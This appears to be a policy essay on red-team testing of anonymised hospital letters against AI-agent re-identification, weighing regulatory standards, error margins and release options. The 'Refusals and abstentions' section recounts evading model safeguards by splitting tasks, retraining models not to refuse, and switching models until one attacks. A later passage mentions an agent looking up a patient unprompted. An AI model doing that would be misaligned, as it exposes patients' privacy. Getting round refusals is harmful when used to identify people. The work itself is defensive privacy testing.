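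| Agent's answer | Letters |
|---|---|
| Right name | 4 |
| Wrong name | 6 |
| No name, because it was not confident | 150 |
| Refusal to try | 40 |

Four correct names in 200 letters is a 2% success rate, with a 95% upper confidence limit a little under 5%. Both are below the 9% threshold that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and Health Canada encourage for published clinical trial reports. But in 100,000 letters, 2% is 2,000 identifiable patients, and the upper limit is about 4,500. A hospital that accepted a 9% success rate could expose 9,000.

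The 9% limit doesn't suit this kind of result. The EMA's *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024) describe it as a maximum risk and give k-anonymity as one way to measure it. If a patient looks the same as ten others, an attacker who picks one of the 11 at random has a 9% chance of being right. That is very different from a release in which 98% of patients are well hidden and the agent can name the other 2%. The hospital should report the number of people it expects to expose as well as the percentage.

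It should also look at the wrong names. Only four of the agent's ten names were right, and an outsider without the originals might not know which four. The ICO does not count an educated guess as a disclosure of personal data, even if it is correct. That offers little reassurance if the agent was sure of the four right names and doubtful about the six wrong ones, because an attacker could keep only the confident answers. If its confidence did not indicate which names were right, readers might connect all ten people with illnesses, including six who have nothing to do with the letters.

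### Refusals and abstentions

An agent that refuses to identify a patient may be following its developer's safety rules, so a refusal is not evidence that the letter is safe. If the hospital leaves out the 40 refusals, the agent's success rate rises from 2% (four in 200) to 2.5% (four in 160). The true rate may be higher if the agent tends to refuse the most sensitive letters.

Attackers can get around refusals. Lermen and colleagues recount that Li, who attacked the Anthropic interviews, avoided the models' safeguards by dividing the work into tasks that each looked harmless. Attackers can also retrain a downloadable model not to refuse. If a model refuses to attack a letter, the hospital should divide the task or try another model until one makes a real attempt.

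An abstention is better evidence, because the agent tried and did not find a convincing answer. But it shows only that this agent failed with these tools and this budget. The agent may have narrowed the field to three women before giving up, and a neighbor could easily choose among them, so the hospital should ask for the other candidates. It should also record refusals and abstentions separately. In Lermen and colleagues' test on 33 interviews, the 22 for which the agent gave no name included both, so the result does not show how many of those scientists were hard to find.

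### The standards in force

An expert who certifies data under the US health privacy rule must find a "very small" risk that "an anticipated recipient" could identify a patient using other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *HIPAA Expert Determination De-Identification Method* (2019). The health department set no number for "very small", according to Hunton's *HHS Publishes Guidance on How to De-Identify Protected Health Information*. The department's 2012 guidance does not mention AI attackers, but an expert could reasonably count anything an agent finds in minutes as "reasonably available".

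The ICO requires publishers in the UK to use the motivated intruder test. Its guidance lists "generative AI chatbot tools" among the intruder's likely resources but does not discuss agents that plan their own searches. The guidance dates from March 2025 and has been under review since a new data law took effect that June.

For clinical trial reports, companies must fill in a form with 18 questions about their methods, the remaining risk and the usefulness of what they publish. None of the questions covers AI attackers, and the EMA's *Summary of changes to the 'External guidance'* (2025) adds nothing about them. The EMA also requires companies to leave in the names of the trial's principal investigators. The names make the research accountable but, like Dr. Hoyt's name, give an agent a clue to the location.

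NIST, the US standards agency, published *De-Identification of Personal Information* in 2015, years before AI agents could search the web. The ICO still links to it, without endorsing it, as one way to explain that data can be more or less identifiable.

EU law changed in September 2025, when the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB*, a case about an EU agency that had passed people's comments to an outside firm without their names. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, draws on the ruling in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which explain that the same information can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. The court still held that the agency should have informed the commenters of who would receive their comments, because the agency itself could identify them when it collected the data.

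Under this approach, Hoyt's letters would remain personal data for a European hospital that kept the originals, but they could be anonymous for an independent research institute that had no realistic way to identify the patients. If the institute was likely to pass them to someone who might be able to identify the patients, the letters would count as personal data for the institute too.

The EDPB does not require zero risk, but the chance of identification has to be "insignificant" for every person in the data. An attack counts as successful even if it works on only one of them, provided the attacker can be confident enough in the answer. By that standard, the hospital's four confident identifications would mean the letters are not anonymous. The hospital could still share them, but EU privacy law would apply, and it would need a legal basis for sharing.

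The EDPB is also the most explicit about AI. It lists "special-purpose AI agents" as a possible means of attack and expects agents to reduce the time and cost of identifying people. These guidelines are not yet final, and were open for comment until October 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

| Standard | What the publisher must show | Numerical limit | AI attackers mentioned |
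|---|---|---|---|
| US expert determination | A "very small" risk from an anticipated recipient | None | No |
| ICO | A motivated intruder would probably fail | None | Yes, chatbots |
| EMA and Health Canada | Low risk of identification after redaction | 9% encouraged | No |
| EDPB draft | An insignificant chance of identification for everyone | None | Yes, agents |

None of the four specifies how capable the attacking model should be or how many attempts it should make, so a publisher could satisfy the wording of any of them with a weak test.

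### Old releases and new attackers

The hospital's published letters stay the same while attackers get better models and more data. The ICO warns that a public release is almost impossible to retract. Morris and colleagues compare redaction to encryption, which is secure only relative to the computing power available to break it. New facts can be as damaging as new models, for example if a newspaper puts its old issues online or a leak exposes a list of the clinic's patients.

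US experts can put a time limit on their certification. Mondaq's *OCR Issues Guidance on Methods for De-Identification of PHI* explains that when the limit expires, an expert must check whether future releases need more redaction. This check doesn't protect copies that people already have.

One response is to add a safety margin, which the EDPB recommends without specifying a size. Suppose the hospital wants to keep the share of identifiable patients below 1% for six years and assumes that attackers' success rate will double every two years. The rate would double three times, so it has to start below 0.125%. To show this by the rule of three, the hospital would need to attack about 2,400 letters without a single success, which would cost roughly $2,400 to $9,600. The doubling time is only a guess, and one large leak of patient data could raise the success rate enough to eliminate the margin.

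Controlled access gives the hospital more lasting protection. The hospital could let researchers read the letters on its computers, block copying and web access, and log every search. Blocking the web would also stop a researcher's AI agent from looking up a patient without being asked. The ICO notes that such controls can let a publisher include more detail, so the researchers might get the treatment dates that a public version would have to omit.

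A contract is much weaker than a legal ban, and the EDPB does not treat the two as equivalent, because the parties can change or ignore a contract. Even strong security can fail. In one of the EDPB's examples, a research institute with excellent security still plans for an employee's mistake or a hacker exposing its data.

Some secrets become less important with time. A company's merger plan may be harmless a month after the announcement, so an agency can hold back the document until then and stop worrying about later attackers. Joan Tarrant's drinking could embarrass her for the rest of her life, and could still embarrass her daughter after she dies. If an agency held back letters like hers for a few years, attackers would have better tools and the secret would not be much safer to reveal.

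Retesting is most useful when the hospital can still withdraw the letters. The ICO recommends reassessing when someone discovers a new attack, related data becomes public, new recipients want access or the purpose changes. A major new AI model should count as a new attack. If the letters are already public, a retest can only help the hospital warn patients and redact the next batch better.

The remaining option is to withhold some letters. Lermen and colleagues point out that earlier research on tables found this to be generally the only effective defense, and they think text deserves similar caution. The hospital would rarely have to withhold the whole batch. It could leave out the few letters that an agent keeps solving and publish only totals for the other information it needs to hide.

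### A graded standard for release

The right test depends on how badly identification would hurt someone and whether the publisher can take the records back. For tables of data, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario sensibly has publishers choose the type of release before they set an acceptable risk.

The following standard combines the evidence and rules discussed so far. No authority has adopted it, and its numbers are judgments. The percentages are 95% upper limits on the share of people the strongest available agent can identify.

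| Harm from identification | Publisher can withdraw access | Permanent public release |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as a routine complaint | File checks and a sample for missed items | The same checks, plus an attack test with a limit of 1% |
| Serious, such as a diagnosis or a debt | Attack test with a limit of 1%, repeated every year | Attack test with a limit of 0.1%, and a person reads every record that contains rare details |
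| Grave, such as an informant's identity | A person reads every record, and only approved readers can see it on the publisher's computers | Publish only a summary, or wait until the danger has passed |

Every attack test in the table should use a different model from the redactor, include control letters and exclude refusals. The publisher should repair or withhold any record that the agent solves, even if the overall result is within the limit. It should also publish the attacking model's name, the date, the budget and the number of people it expects to be identifiable.

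Hoyt's letters belong in the middle row. The result of four in 200 fails both of that row's limits, so the hospital would have to remove the clues that identified those patients and test again. To give researchers controlled access under the 1% limit, it would need a sample of about 300 letters in which no patient was identified. To publish the letters, it would need about 3,000. Even then, up to 100 of the 100,000 patients might be identifiable, and the hospital would have to decide whether the public benefit justified that risk.

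A percentage means little for a release as small as 50 letters. The hospital can instead attack every letter, at a cost of a few dollars each.

### Cost

Three thousand attempts at $1 to $4 each would cost $3,000 to $12,000. Checking the answers would take an employee about 100 hours at two minutes a letter. Repairs could take more staff time than that, and the rewriting could remove harmless facts.

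A large hospital could afford this, but a town clerk who answers a few records requests a month might not. The standard doesn't require an attack test for minor matters if the records stay under the town's control, but a public answer to a request would still need one. A regulator could help by running a shared testing service. Without that service, small offices would probably skip the test or refuse to release the records.

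Someone looking for Joan Tarrant could use an ordinary text search to find the few letters about veterinarians or fires, and pay an agent to examine only those. So although attacking all 100,000 letters would cost $100,000 to $400,000, which few people would spend out of curiosity, that cost is not a good reason to skip the test attack.

### A pretext for secrecy

Officials could also cite the risk of AI re-identification as an excuse to withhold embarrassing records. Requesters would find this hard to challenge because nearly every document contains something that a future AI agent might connect to a person.

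In an ICO example, a researcher asks a public authority for the same statistics every year. The authority provides them for three years and refuses in the fourth. By then the program has fewer participants, a high-profile event has given people a reason to identify them, and news reports have made more information available. Those are good reasons to refuse, but public interest in the program is also greatest after such an event, so an authority that wanted to avoid scrutiny could give the same reasons.

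The rules for clinical trials show how to limit this kind of abuse. The EMA does not let companies black out whole accounts of what happened to a patient. It expects them to leave reports of side effects visible and makes them justify any departure from its guidance. Companies must also list the most useful facts in their reports and explain how they preserved those facts.

Agencies could follow similar rules. An official who cites the risk of an AI attack would have to run one, give the full log to a judge or independent reviewer, and withhold only the passages that the AI agent used. Embarrassment to the agency would not count as harm. The reviewer could also rerun the attack, since the official might have given the agent inside information.

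This safeguard conflicts with the safety margin, because the margin protects people from attacks that nobody can carry out yet. Dropping the margin would expose patients to attacks by later models, while accepting predicted attacks as grounds for secrecy would let officials withhold almost anything. A reasonable compromise is to allow a margin for private people, such as patients, victims and witnesses, but require an agency to show a successful attack before it can hide what its own officials did.
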